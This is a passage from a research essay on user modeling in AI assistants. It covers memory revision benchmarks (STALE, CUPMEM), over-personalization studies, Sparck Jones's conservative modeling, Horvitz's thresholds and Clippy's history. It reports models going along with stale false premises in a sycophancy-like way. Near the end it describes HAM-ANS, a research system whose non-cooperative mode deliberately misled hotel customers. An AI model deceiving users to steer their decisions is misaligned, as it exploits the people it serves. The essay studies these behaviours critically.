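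*User Modeling in Expert Man-Machine Interfaces* (Brajnik, Guida and Tasso, 1990) describes an early system called UM-tool. When a value in the user model changed, UM-tool checked whether the stereotypes that depended on it still applied. If it dropped a stereotype, it also deleted the values that rested on that stereotype, which could lead it to drop others. But the design assumed that users don't change while the system is modeling them, so revising the model mainly meant correcting mistakes.

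In their sample session, a program for searching scientific literature missed a sign that its profile of the user might be out of date. The user was a computer scientist, and according to his profile, his search terms tended to be too specific outside his field. He now wanted papers on medical scanners and mentioned that he would be teaching a course on specialized medical machines. Someone about to teach a subject may well know its vocabulary, but the program didn't reassess the old entry. It still treated his terms as too specific, offered broader ones, and gave those much more weight in the search.

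*A Flexible Tool for Assumption-Based User Modeling* (Brajnik, Tasso and Vaccher, 1991) describes the second version of UMT, the successor to UM-tool. An application passes facts about the user to UMT, which adds defaults from stereotypes that fit the user and applies rules to derive further conclusions. UMT records what each conclusion is based on. Other rules define which combinations of values are impossible. When UMT finds such a combination, it traces the contradiction back to the assumptions that led to it. It then works out all the alternative user models that are free of contradictions and as complete as possible.

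The application needs a single model, so UMT must choose one of the alternatives. The developer ranks the sources of information, for instance in the order Rich had suggested (statements, inferences, stereotypes). UMT picks the model with the most entries from the highest-ranked source. If two models tie, it compares the number of entries from the next source, and so on. It keeps the other models in case later information makes one of them more plausible.

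### A cyclist breaks a leg

An example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this differs from what many of today's memory systems do. A user tells an assistant that they enjoy biking to work every day and asks for gear recommendations. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it means the assistant can no longer rely on the earlier memory to predict how the user will get to work next week.

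Suppose a system built like UMT had stored these entries about the user:

| Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Cycles to work every day | User's statement in May |
| Prefers routes with bike lanes | Cycling to work |
| Gets exercise on workdays | Cycling to work |
| Home address | User's statement in May |
| Lives near the office | Cycling to work; also, separately, the home address |
| Broke a leg | User's statement in November |
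| Can't ride a bike for now | The broken leg |

Suppose also that a developer has written a rule that people who can't ride a bike don't cycle to work. UMT would find the contradiction and build two models, one of a user who cycles and has no broken leg, and one of a user who has a broken leg and doesn't cycle. The second model would omit the preference for bike lanes and the workday exercise, because only the cycling supported them. It would keep "lives near the office", because the address also supports it.

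UMT would then choose the wrong model. Each model contains two statements from the user, so they tie on the highest-ranked source, and the cyclist model wins on inferences, three to two. The criterion that Brajnik and colleagues describe counts sources but ignores dates, and UMT has had more time to draw inferences from an old belief. A developer could fix this by ranking recent statements above earlier ones, since *A shell for developing non-monotonic user modeling systems* (Brajnik and Tasso, 1994) describes the criterion as programmable. UMT would then choose the model of the user with the broken leg. It would also still have the cyclist model, and could return to it when the leg healed without asking all the same questions again.

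Many current systems store memories as text and retrieve the ones closest in meaning to the user's request. If this user asks for a commute plan for the week, "User cycles to work every day" is a close match. "User broke a leg playing basketball" is about sport and injury, so it may rank lower or not be retrieved. If both entries are retrieved, the language model has to infer from the injury that the user probably isn't cycling, while also writing the plan. The preference for bike lanes is a separate entry with no link to the cycling entry, so the system can retrieve it alone when the user asks for something else, such as directions to the hospital.

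### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues published STALE in May 2026 to measure how well systems handle cases like this. It has 400 scenarios covering more than 100 everyday topics. In each one, something the user says later invalidates an earlier belief without openly contradicting it. In direct conflicts, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In propagated conflicts, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the commute.

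A language model wrote the pairs of statements. A second model acted as a judge and rejected pairs that weren't plausible, didn't conflict or made the conflict too obvious, and human experts then reviewed and edited the scenarios. The researchers expanded each statement into a conversation and placed the two conversations in a long chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, among others on unrelated subjects. They then asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

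- One asks directly about the old belief, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
- One takes the old belief for granted: since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- One is an ordinary request that mentions neither the old belief nor the new information, such as a commute plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure is for direct conflicts and the second is for propagated ones. The last two rows are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The other models received the chat history directly as input.

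| System | Asked directly | Old belief taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

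Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems. It recognized 92% of the direct conflicts when asked directly about the old belief, but only 30% when the question was based on that belief. So in most of these cases the model could detect that the user had stopped cycling and would still write the maintenance plan. This resembles sycophancy, though it can happen even when the user holds no opinion for the model to agree with. It matters in practice because people usually ask an assistant for help, often with assumptions built into the request, and rarely ask whether its memories are out of date.

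Propagated conflicts were harder for almost every system. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23 points on them when asked directly, and Qwen3.5-27B lost 34.

The scores have some limitations. A language model graded the answers, although its grades agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time. Some of the propagated conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who had got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. An assistant that hesitated to change its record of where the user lives might lose points for sensible caution.

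All 1,200 questions also concern beliefs that have become invalid, so the scores don't measure whether a system is too quick to give up beliefs that are still true. That would be a serious fault in a real assistant, which might, for example, wrongly assume that a user who mentions a sore knee has stopped cycling.

The results are also aging fast, since the newest models tested came out in February and March 2026 and later ones may do much better. How much better is hard to guess, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out about a month apart but scored 55.2% and 15.7%. The researchers also didn't test the memory features built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense, it needs only the date, but connecting a basketball injury with a commute requires working out how one fact affects another.

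### When the right memory comes back and doesn't help

Of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem scored higher than the model alone, with 17.8% against 8.7%. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%.

The researchers found that retrieval was not LightMem's main problem. For the two kinds of question that mention the old belief, the new information was among the 20 retrieved entries in 77.5% of cases. But the old information ranked first in more than 84% of cases, and the new information in less than 8%. When a question took the old belief for granted, LightMem failed 99% of the time even when it had retrieved the new information.

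The old belief had less of an advantage with ordinary requests, ranking first in only 25.5% of cases. The new information was somewhere on the list in 67.8%. LightMem still failed on 78.6% of the requests for which it had the new information, so better ranking alone would not have been enough.

LightMem could have fixed the problem earlier. When new information arrives, it retrieves the three most closely related entries and decides whether any needs an update. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. It kept the rest alongside the new information, and nothing in memory showed which was current. LightMem was running on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might mark more of them.

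Other evidence suggests that models tend to leave such conflicts unresolved until someone asks a question. Chao and colleagues examined attention, a measure of how much a model draws on one piece of text while processing another, in two Qwen models. The models drew only weakly on the earlier conversation while processing the later one, but drew clearly on both while processing the question. When they answered ordinary requests correctly, they tended to draw relatively more on the later conversation while processing the question. The researchers don't claim that this correlation shows the cause of the errors. The results fit the idea that a model weighs the old and new statements against each other only when it has a question to answer.

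Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested more directly how much an outdated statement reduces accuracy. They used numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject, and they told the models this rule. For each of 74 questions, they gave the models the current statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% correct to 44.6%, and the larger and newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 answers that changed from right to wrong gave the outdated fact.

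Raising the limit on retrieved statements from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, even though the current statement was included every time. A memory system that retrieves extra statements to be safe may therefore do worse than one that retrieves fewer.

This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for personal memories. Its "current" facts are invented and often contradict what the models learned in training. For example, one names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated statement names the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have preferred the old statements because they were familiar. A model has no such prior knowledge of how a particular user gets to work. LightMem's results show that the problem also occurs with personal memories, but these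 two studies don't show how large it is without the effect of familiarity.

### Revising memories as new information arrives

Chao and colleagues also built CUPMEM, a prototype that resolves conflicts when it saves new information rather than when it answers. It files each memory under a domain of the user's life and a specific slot within that domain. When a new conversation comes in, a language model extracts whatever may have changed. It then looks for older memories the change could affect, searching the same slot, other slots the change might reach, and a few more entries from the whole store. In the broken leg example, this search should lead from health to commuting.

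The model then decides whether to keep each older memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. Marking the matter as unknown suits the cyclist, because a broken leg rules out the bike but doesn't show whether the user will take the bus or work from home. CUPMEM answers later requests from the active memories and treats stale ones as history. If the user makes a request that assumes a stale belief is still true, CUPMEM is meant to reject that assumption.

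CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that asked about the old belief or assumed it was still true. GPT-4o-mini alone answered none of the questions that assumed the old belief correctly. With CUPMEM, it answered 78% of them correctly for direct conflicts and 75% for propagated ones. This is good evidence that a weak model can resist a false assumption if its memory has already labeled the assumption as false.

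Scores on ordinary requests improved much less, to 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for propagated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on them with no memory system. One possible reason for CUPMEM's low scores is that marking the cycling as stale stops the assistant from recommending the bike but doesn't make it plan around a leg in a cast. The difference between the underlying models may also matter, and only a test of CUPMEM with a stronger model could separate the two explanations. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM after studying how other systems failed on STALE, so it may do worse on other kinds of conflict.

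### Why reason maintenance stayed small

CUPMEM revises beliefs using judgment rather than the fixed rules UMT used. UMT depended on its developer to anticipate every important contradiction. Kobsa notes that the developer had to define each one explicitly, and that applications had to supply UMT with facts about the user, since it didn't draw any from the conversation itself. This approach was feasible for the tourist advice program that Brajnik and colleagues used to test UMT. In open conversation, a broken leg affects a commute, a gym membership, a ski trip and perhaps a plan to rent a fourth-floor apartment, and nobody could write rules for everything people might mention.

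Even with the rules in place, UMT had two main limitations, according to Brajnik and colleagues: a combinatorial explosion in the number of alternative models and a record of dependencies that never stops growing. Two conflicting assumptions produce two consistent models, one for each assumption. A second, unrelated conflict makes four, and 20 such conflicts make more than a million. The researchers planned to discard models that were unlikely ever to become plausible, but UMT would then lose some of its ability to return to an old model when circumstances changed back.

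Language models remove the need to write most of these rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 69% of the propagated conflicts when asked, without being given a rule that broken legs interfere with cycling. A language model can also compare new information with a few likely candidates, as CUPMEM does, without working out every consistent version of the user. But its judgments are unreliable in a way that UMT's were not. Given the same rules and facts, UMT would always withdraw the same entries, whereas LightMem retrieved the right entry but usually didn't change it.

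Recorded dependencies would still help with beliefs that an assistant infers. When it infers from a remark about cycling that the user "prefers routes with bike lanes", it could store a short link between the preference and the remark. If it later becomes doubtful that the user cycles, a simple program can follow the link and flag the preference too, with no further judgment from the model. But nobody can record a link in advance between the cycling and a leg that the user breaks six months later. A language model already has the general knowledge about legs and bicycles needed to find that connection, whereas UMT's developers had to write it down.

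## When to use what the system knows about the user

An answer may be better without a belief about the user, even when that belief is well founded and up to date. Gemini's itinerary full of coffee shops, for example, came from an accurate memory. In 1989, Sparck Jones argued that people were usually wrong to assume, as many did, that a system could only gain from a richer user model. She proposed a way to tell which knowledge is worth using.

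### What the task needs

Sparck Jones sorts facts about a user by whether they bear on the decision the system was built to make. Those that do, such as a patient's temperature in a program that diagnoses disease, are decision properties, and the rest are non-decision properties. The same fact can be either, depending on the system. A user's political beliefs are a decision property for a program that advises people how to vote but not for one that teaches arithmetic.

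Facts about a user that don't affect the system's decision can still be useful, because a user model can help the system reach the correct decision (effectiveness), reach it with little effort (efficiency), and present it in a way that people understand and perhaps find agreeable (acceptability). For example, a clerk might use a program to work out social security benefits for an elderly disabled woman. The program needs to know about her disability for effectiveness, because it affects the amount she is due. Her disability can also guide the search for possible benefits and help to explain the result. Her poor sight doesn't affect the amount, but it is a good reason to offer her a leaflet in large print.

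Reliable evidence is hard to get. In Sparck Jones's example, the program tries to judge whether the woman is honest. She states her pension to the penny, reports small gifts from a priest and mentions that her daughter sometimes visits. Each detail suggests she is honest, but someone who gives an exact figure may just like accuracy. A program can ask about decision properties directly, and these tend to form a small, related set, so one helps confirm another. Non-decision properties are numerous and mostly unconnected, and users tend to reveal them only in passing.

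She therefore recommends conservative modeling. A system should concentrate on decision properties, avoid deep guesses about the user's mind, and not infer too much from the guesses it does make.

### Not on Sunday

Her clearest example is a program that recommends ways to travel. A client asks whether they can get to Istanbul by train. They may be short of money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the program assumes they are short of money, it might reply that even the train costs $100. If it assumes they enjoy trains, it might suggest the Orient Express. Either reply will seem odd if the guess is wrong. The program could ask about the client's reasons, but a client with no such motive may find the question irritating. Or it could list the trains with their times, types and costs, and leave the choice to the client, who knows their own reasons.

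In a second version, the client wants to go by train, "but not on Sunday". The only train is a Sunday excursion called the Fun Special. The program might infer that the client is religious and mention the train with regret, as a "so-called" Fun Special, instead of recommending it warmly. But people avoid Sunday travel for many reasons, such as a child's football match, and asking about the client's religion would be far too elaborate. Sparck Jones thinks the safest and best reply is simply that the only available train is on Sundays.

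Sparck Jones accepts that the program still has to remember that the client wants to avoid Sundays, or it might book a Sunday ticket. She writes that when a system makes decisions about a person, it has to model the properties those decisions depend on and make every effort to get them right, even if this is very difficult. Tutoring programs had already done this, at least in narrow, well-structured subjects. Under her rule, a system can make heavy use of whatever the task requires but should use everything else with restraint.

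### A threshold for acting

In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft used probabilities to approach the same problem. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then decided whether to open the calendar for them.

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), and the system either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A). Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

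acting: *p* × u(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: *p* × u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(¬A,¬G)

Let *b* be the benefit of acting when the user has the goal, which is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Let *c* be the cost of acting when they don't, which is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

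If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should act when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is four times the good, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

The table applies this to Sparck Jones's examples. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Possible action | *p* | *b* | *c* | Threshold | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Sunday trains as unsuitable | 0.98 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | Yes |
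| Word the reply for a religious client | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | No |
| Offer large print to someone who may have poor sight | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 0.11 | Yes |

The first two results agree with Sparck Jones. Guessing the user's religion isn't worthwhile because the evidence is weak, a right guess makes a sentence only slightly more tactful, and a wrong one may puzzle or offend. She was already weighing drawbacks against benefits when she called religion a "high cost, low payoff property" in the social security example. But her rule and the threshold can give different answers, as they do for the large print. Poor sight is a non-decision property and the evidence for it is weak, yet the offer is worth making because a mistake does little harm.

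Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user. Suppose opening the calendar has a value of 10 if the user wants it opened and −10 if they don't, while asking first has values of 7 and −2. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants it opened is below 0.22, ask if it is between 0.22 and 0.73, and open it if it is above 0.73. Asking helps less when the question itself is unwelcome, as one about religion would be.

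The utilities also depend on the situation. Opening an unwanted calendar is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to open a wanted one is worse when they are in a hurry. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly.

For an assistant with memory, *p* has to be the probability that the user wants a fact used in this answer, which may be much lower than the probability that the fact is true. An assistant might be 95% sure that a user likes coffee shops. If only one in five users who like coffee shops would want that to shape their plans for a trip to Australia, *p* is about 0.19 (0.95 × 0.2). Grundy's user models included confidence ratings, which today's memories don't keep. Even if they did, the ratings would cover only the probability that the fact is true.

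### What Office kept of Lumière

Horvitz had earlier worked on a system that estimated whether a user would welcome help. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel. They began with an experiment in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants believed that an experimental help system was watching them.

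The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because people took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice they grew more cautious. They gave less advice, broke it into small steps, and used conditional wording such as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

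The Excel prototype was cautious in some of these ways. It offered unprompted help only when the estimated probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, which the user could change with a slider. *Lumiere Project* calls the slider a "volume control" for interruptions. The help appeared in a small window that closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it. The prototype did not offer the same help again until its estimate of the most likely topics had changed.

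In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that was by default a paper clip, later known as Clippy. It grew out of Lumière but left out much of the prototype, as Horvitz and colleagues explain:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Lasting profile of the user's skill | Yes | No |
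| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Words in a user's question | Combined with recent actions | Analyzed separately |
| Inferred help | Offered when the probability passed the user's threshold | Given only when the user asked |

The statistical part of the Assistant, which came from Lumière, did not interrupt users. According to Horvitz's project page, the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that made the character appear with tips. The researchers had worried that the tips would be distracting.

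One of the tips became notorious. If someone started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F∗cking Clown*, a memoir by a member of the Office team, calls this "really *the* mistake". Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

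Clippy's guess that someone who typed "Dear" and a name was writing a letter must usually have been right. But its rule didn't account for whether they wanted help, and most people know how to write a letter. A record of the user's skill might have helped determine this, but Clippy had none. Clippy is therefore a poor argument against user models, because the part that annoyed people hardly used one.

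The two sides disagree about what would have worked better. Horvitz hoped that later versions would use Lumière's method to decide when to interrupt. According to the memoir, the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many choices at any moment. It is hard to say who is right without a comparison of the two designs on the same users. The human experts' difficulties in the experiment give the memoir's argument some support.

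### Interrupting and narrowing

Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, attributes the Assistant's mixed reception partly to the difficulty of its task but mainly to its obtrusiveness, since it demanded people's attention while they were trying to do something else. Jameson adds that systems that adapt to their users can become hard to predict and understand, take control away from the user, threaten privacy, and narrow the user's experience. Jameson (2009), in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*, compares such problems to the side effects of a medicine, which may have no obvious connection with its benefits, so a system can work as designed and still cause them.

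Memory causes less interruption in a chat assistant that waits for requests. A needless remark about the user's dog takes only a moment to read. Narrowing answers to fit what the assistant remembers is probably the more serious risk, because the user may not notice it. Someone who asks about socks and sees only running socks may not realize that the answer would have been broader if the assistant hadn't remembered their marathon.

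Most of the side effects that Jameson analyzes in detail can fade as users gain experience, but the narrowing of what they try tends to get worse. Recommendations may broaden that range at first. Over time, however, the system mostly gets evidence about tastes already in its user model, as Grundy did. Some narrowing is welcome. Jameson doubts that many people regret missing the messages their spam filter blocks.

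Asking permission doesn't solve everything, because the requests themselves interrupt the user. Jameson describes an office system that learned to operate a fan, window and shades. For each type of action, users could let the system act alone or have it ask through a dialog box on their computer, but many were still unhappy. Acceptance improved significantly when the designers reduced the cost of asking, in Horvitz's terms, by moving the system's messages to a separate small screen and adding quieter ways to announce or suggest an action.

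### How often memories intrude

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether language models use personal knowledge where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items built around 20 people from a set of long conversations. The items cover sycophancy, irrelevance and repetition. Hu, Long and colleagues tested six language models with each of four memory systems and with no memory.

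The irrelevance items include 318 questions that have nothing to do with the user's stored interests. For instance, a user who often discusses cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Another 100 are bait questions, which resemble something in memory but don't require it. A language model scored how well each answer avoided unnecessary personal references, with 100 the best score.

Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 on the unrelated questions. Its score fell to 77.6 with a basic system that retrieves past conversation, and to between 38.0 and 48.2 with three more elaborate memory systems. Scores were lower on the bait questions, at 59.0 with basic retrieval and 36.6 to 46.2 with the other systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than GPT-4o-mini on both kinds of question with every memory system. Across all the models and all three kinds of fault, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2%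 to 61.1%.

To test for repetition, the researchers asked several different questions related to one interest and measured how similar the answers were. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 71.9 without memory to between 54.0 and 63.3 with it, which means its answers became more similar. This is consistent with Jameson's worry about narrowing, but the measure is crude, because some similarity is appropriate when, for example, a vegetarian asks for five dinner ideas.

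A model without memory can't bring up a hobby it has no record of, so its near-perfect score on irrelevance follows from the test's design. The results show that models with memory often bring up personal details where they shouldn't, but not that people would be better off without memory. The models are also well behind today's best, and the researchers didn't test the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

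Hu and colleagues traced the problem to two stages. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. A stricter similarity search would help with HTTP but not with the bait, which is designed to resemble the stored memories.

However, a system with poor recall can also overuse what it remembers. On a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, the systems MEMOS and Mem0 scored 77.9 and 6.1, yet their overall scores for over-personalization were close (41.9 and 46.3). Mem0 brought up irrelevant memories and also failed to recall the ones it needed.

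*BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models with memory hold back a user's preferences when the norms of formal communication call for it. For example, someone who enjoys jokes in a chat may not want them in a letter to a bank. Models that applied suitable preferences more often also applied unsuitable ones more often. *BenchPreS* concludes that models treat preferences as instructions for every occasion, so differences between models reflect how strongly they apply preferences in general. Reasoning and prompts to be selective changed the models' behavior but didn't solve the problem.

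### Testing restraint

*PersistBench* (2026), by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, measures both kinds of mistake. In 200 of its items, memories from one part of the user's life might wrongly influence an answer about another. The paper calls this form of over-personalization cross-domain leakage, and the median failure rate on these items was 53%. In another 100 items, the answer needs a memory, and a further 200 test sycophancy.

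Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, used these items to test whether the layout of the memories makes a difference to seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models. Normally the model receives the memories as one long list. The researchers had a language model sort them under headings such as health, finance and employment, without changing their wording. In the most successful version, that model could add up to two headings if the standard eleven didn't cover something.

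They also tried different instructions, and a filter that passed on only memories similar to the request. The table shows average failure rates in percent, so lower is better in both columns:

| What the model received | Used irrelevant memories | Failed to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| Memories under flexible headings | about 47 | 20.7 |
| Plain list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1 | 31.6 |
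| Flexible headings, with the same instruction | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4 | 71.3 |

The headings reduced irrelevant use by 8.8 points on average and slightly improved the use of needed memories. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the account in *BenchPreS* is incomplete, because the models became slightly more selective instead of just using memory less. Hannoon and colleagues found that headings help most when the memories and the request clearly belong to separate parts of life. They help less when a memory belongs to several parts, such as a user's diabetes, which is a health matter but also affects restaurant choices and travel.

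The instruction to ignore memories unless they are clearly necessary is close to Sparck Jones's rule. It halved the use of irrelevant memories, but models missed needed memories more often, 31.6% of the time instead of 23.3%. If requests that need a memory were as common as requests that don't, the instruction would be worthwhile unless missing a needed memory did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as using an irrelevant one. The similarity filter reduced irrelevant use only slightly further and made models miss most of the memories they needed. On the same assumption, it would beat the plain list only if missing a needed memory did less than about two thirds as much harm as using an irrelevant one.

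These estimates are rough. The items are designed to elicit mistakes, so irrelevant use is probably less common in everyday conversation, which would weaken the case for restraint. Each request came with at most about 16 memories, whereas a real user may have hundreds. A language model judged the answers, and no users said how much either mistake bothered them.

Still, the results support Sparck Jones's advice to be conservative about using what a system knows, though not her advice to limit what it stores. Each of her systems had one job, so a designer could list the decision properties in advance, but a general assistant gets a new job with every request. Being vegetarian is a decision property when the user wants a recipe and irrelevant when they ask about HTTP, and nobody can know which request will come next. The assistant therefore has to identify the decision properties each time it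 answers, and the bait in OP-Bench shows how easily it can get this wrong.

### Where knowing more helps

Used in this way, her rule permits a lot of personalization. The Singapore traveler in OpenAI's example didn't mention disliking cramped seating, but that dislike is a decision property for choosing a restaurant. Leaving it out would make the recommendation worse, and leaving out an allergy could be dangerous. If missing an allergy does a hundred times as much harm as mentioning one needlessly, the assistant should mention it whenever the chance that it matters is above about 1%.

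Some older systems had measured benefits from knowing their users. Jameson cites a series of studies by Corbett that showed the added value of tutoring programs that adapt to each learner. The benefit isn't automatic, though, because VanLehn and colleagues found that a learning environment could work well without a model of the learner. IBM researchers built software that adjusts keyboard settings for people who tend to hold keys down too long. Asking these users doesn't work well, because they may not know which setting suits them, and for some it changes from day to day. The software instead infers the setting from their typing and changes it cautiously, and a study found no sign that this made the keyboard unpredictable.

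In both cases the useful knowledge was something the system's decisions depended on. The tutor used what a student knows, and the keyboard software used how someone types. There is much less evidence that other personal details improve an answer. The 100 PersistBench items that call for a memory show that models can use one when it is relevant, but they don't measure how much this helps the user.

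An assistant can also reduce the harm a wrong guess would do. The experts in the Lumière experiment did this by using conditional wording, and one of Horvitz's principles is "doing less", but correctly, when the system is uncertain. In the example of the coffee lover's trip to Australia, *p* was 0.19. If building the itinerary around coffee shops would gain 5 when welcome and lose 5 when not, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant shouldn't do it. It could instead plan an ordinary trip and add one line offering to include some coffee shops. If that would gain 3 when welcome and lose only 0.5 when not, the threshold falls to 0.14, and the offer is worth making.

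## Using a model of the user's views to correct, agree or persuade

The last section covered facts about users themselves, such as their taste in coffee shops or their poor sight. Wahlster's tutoring program also recorded a student's false belief about the capital of California. An assistant that knows about a false belief can correct it, agree with it to please the user, or take advantage of it.

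### Whales and fish

Early dialogue researchers mostly thought about correction, which Kass and Finin list among the uses of a user model. They note that many systems relied on what Martha Pollack called the appropriate query assumption, that users know how to ask for the information they need. But people who consult an expert often don't know how to ask. They may leave out something important or have a plan that won't work, and then a literal answer doesn't help them much.

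Jerrold Kaplan's database program COOP, from around 1980, handled a simple case, in which the user's mistake could be found from the question alone. Suppose someone asks which students failed a course last spring, and the course didn't run then. "None" is true, but it lets the user go on believing that the course ran, and perhaps conclude that everyone passed. COOP would check what the question took for granted and reply that nobody had taught the course that term.

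Kathleen McCoy's program ROMPER, from the mid-1980s, also tried to work out why the user was wrong. In one of McCoy's examples, the user says they thought whales were fish. ROMPER replies that whales are mammals, and acknowledges that the user may have thought otherwise because whales have fins and live in the water. It then supports the correction by explaining that whales breathe through lungs, while fish have gills, and that whales feed their young with milk.

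To build this reply, the program searches its model of the user for features that whales and fish share, since these probably explain the mistake, and its own knowledge for features that distinguish them. If it had stored the user's belief that whales are fish as one of its own facts, it would have found nothing to correct.

In 1988, Kobsa, in *User Models and Discourse Models*, described a general way to keep such beliefs apart. BGP-MS, short for "belief, goal and plan maintenance system", divides its knowledge into partitions. SB stands for what the system believes, UB for what the user believes, and MB for mutual belief, meaning what both believe and know that they share. The labels can be combined. ROMPER and BGP-MS were separate programs, but McCoy's example shows what the main partitions are for:

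| Partition | What it holds | In the whale example |
|---|---|---|
| SB | The system's own beliefs | Whales are mammals |
| SBUB | The system's private assumptions about the user's beliefs | The user probably doesn't know that whales have lungs |
| MB(UB) | Beliefs that both sides know the user holds | Whales are fish |
| MB(SB) | Beliefs that both sides know the system holds | Whales are mammals, once the system has said so |
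| MB | Shared beliefs | Whales live in the water |

If the user accepts the correction, "whales are mammals" goes into MB. If not, MB(UB) and MB(SB) keep their conflicting entries, and the system has a record of an open disagreement. BGP-MS handled goals the same way and didn't need to reconcile the user's with the system's. Kobsa explains that when a system told a user it declined one of their goals, BGP-MS inferred that both now knew the user wanted it and the system didn't.

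### A hotel room and a pair of boots

HAM-ANS, a German dialogue system of the early 1980s, could use a model of its user to persuade. One of its applications was booking hotel rooms. Users mentioned some of their preferences, and according to Kass and Finin the system could infer others from these. It also had a non-cooperative mode, which Jameson and Wahlster described in 1982 and in which, Kobsa reports, it deliberately misled users to influence their decisions about particular rooms.

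The same kind of knowledge can serve either mode. If a program has a record that a guest cares about quiet, it can offer a room at the back, or it can offer the room over the bar and talk about the view to distract from the noise. Kobsa warned that user models might come to serve a company's interests, and called HAM-ANS a small example. HAM-ANS was a research program, and he doesn't say how well the deception worked.

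Companies now use conversations with assistants to choose advertisements. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use what people say to Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It matches ads to the subject of the conversation and can also draw on past chats. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI promises that they don't influence what ChatGPT writes and that advertisers don't see the conversations.

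HAM-ANS's answers were themselves misleading, whereas Meta and OpenAI describe ads that are separate from the answer. Their descriptions are not independent evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the ads affect the answers, because a hotel recommendation reads the same whether it reflects the guest's taste or the hotel's advertising budget.

### "Was I wrong?"

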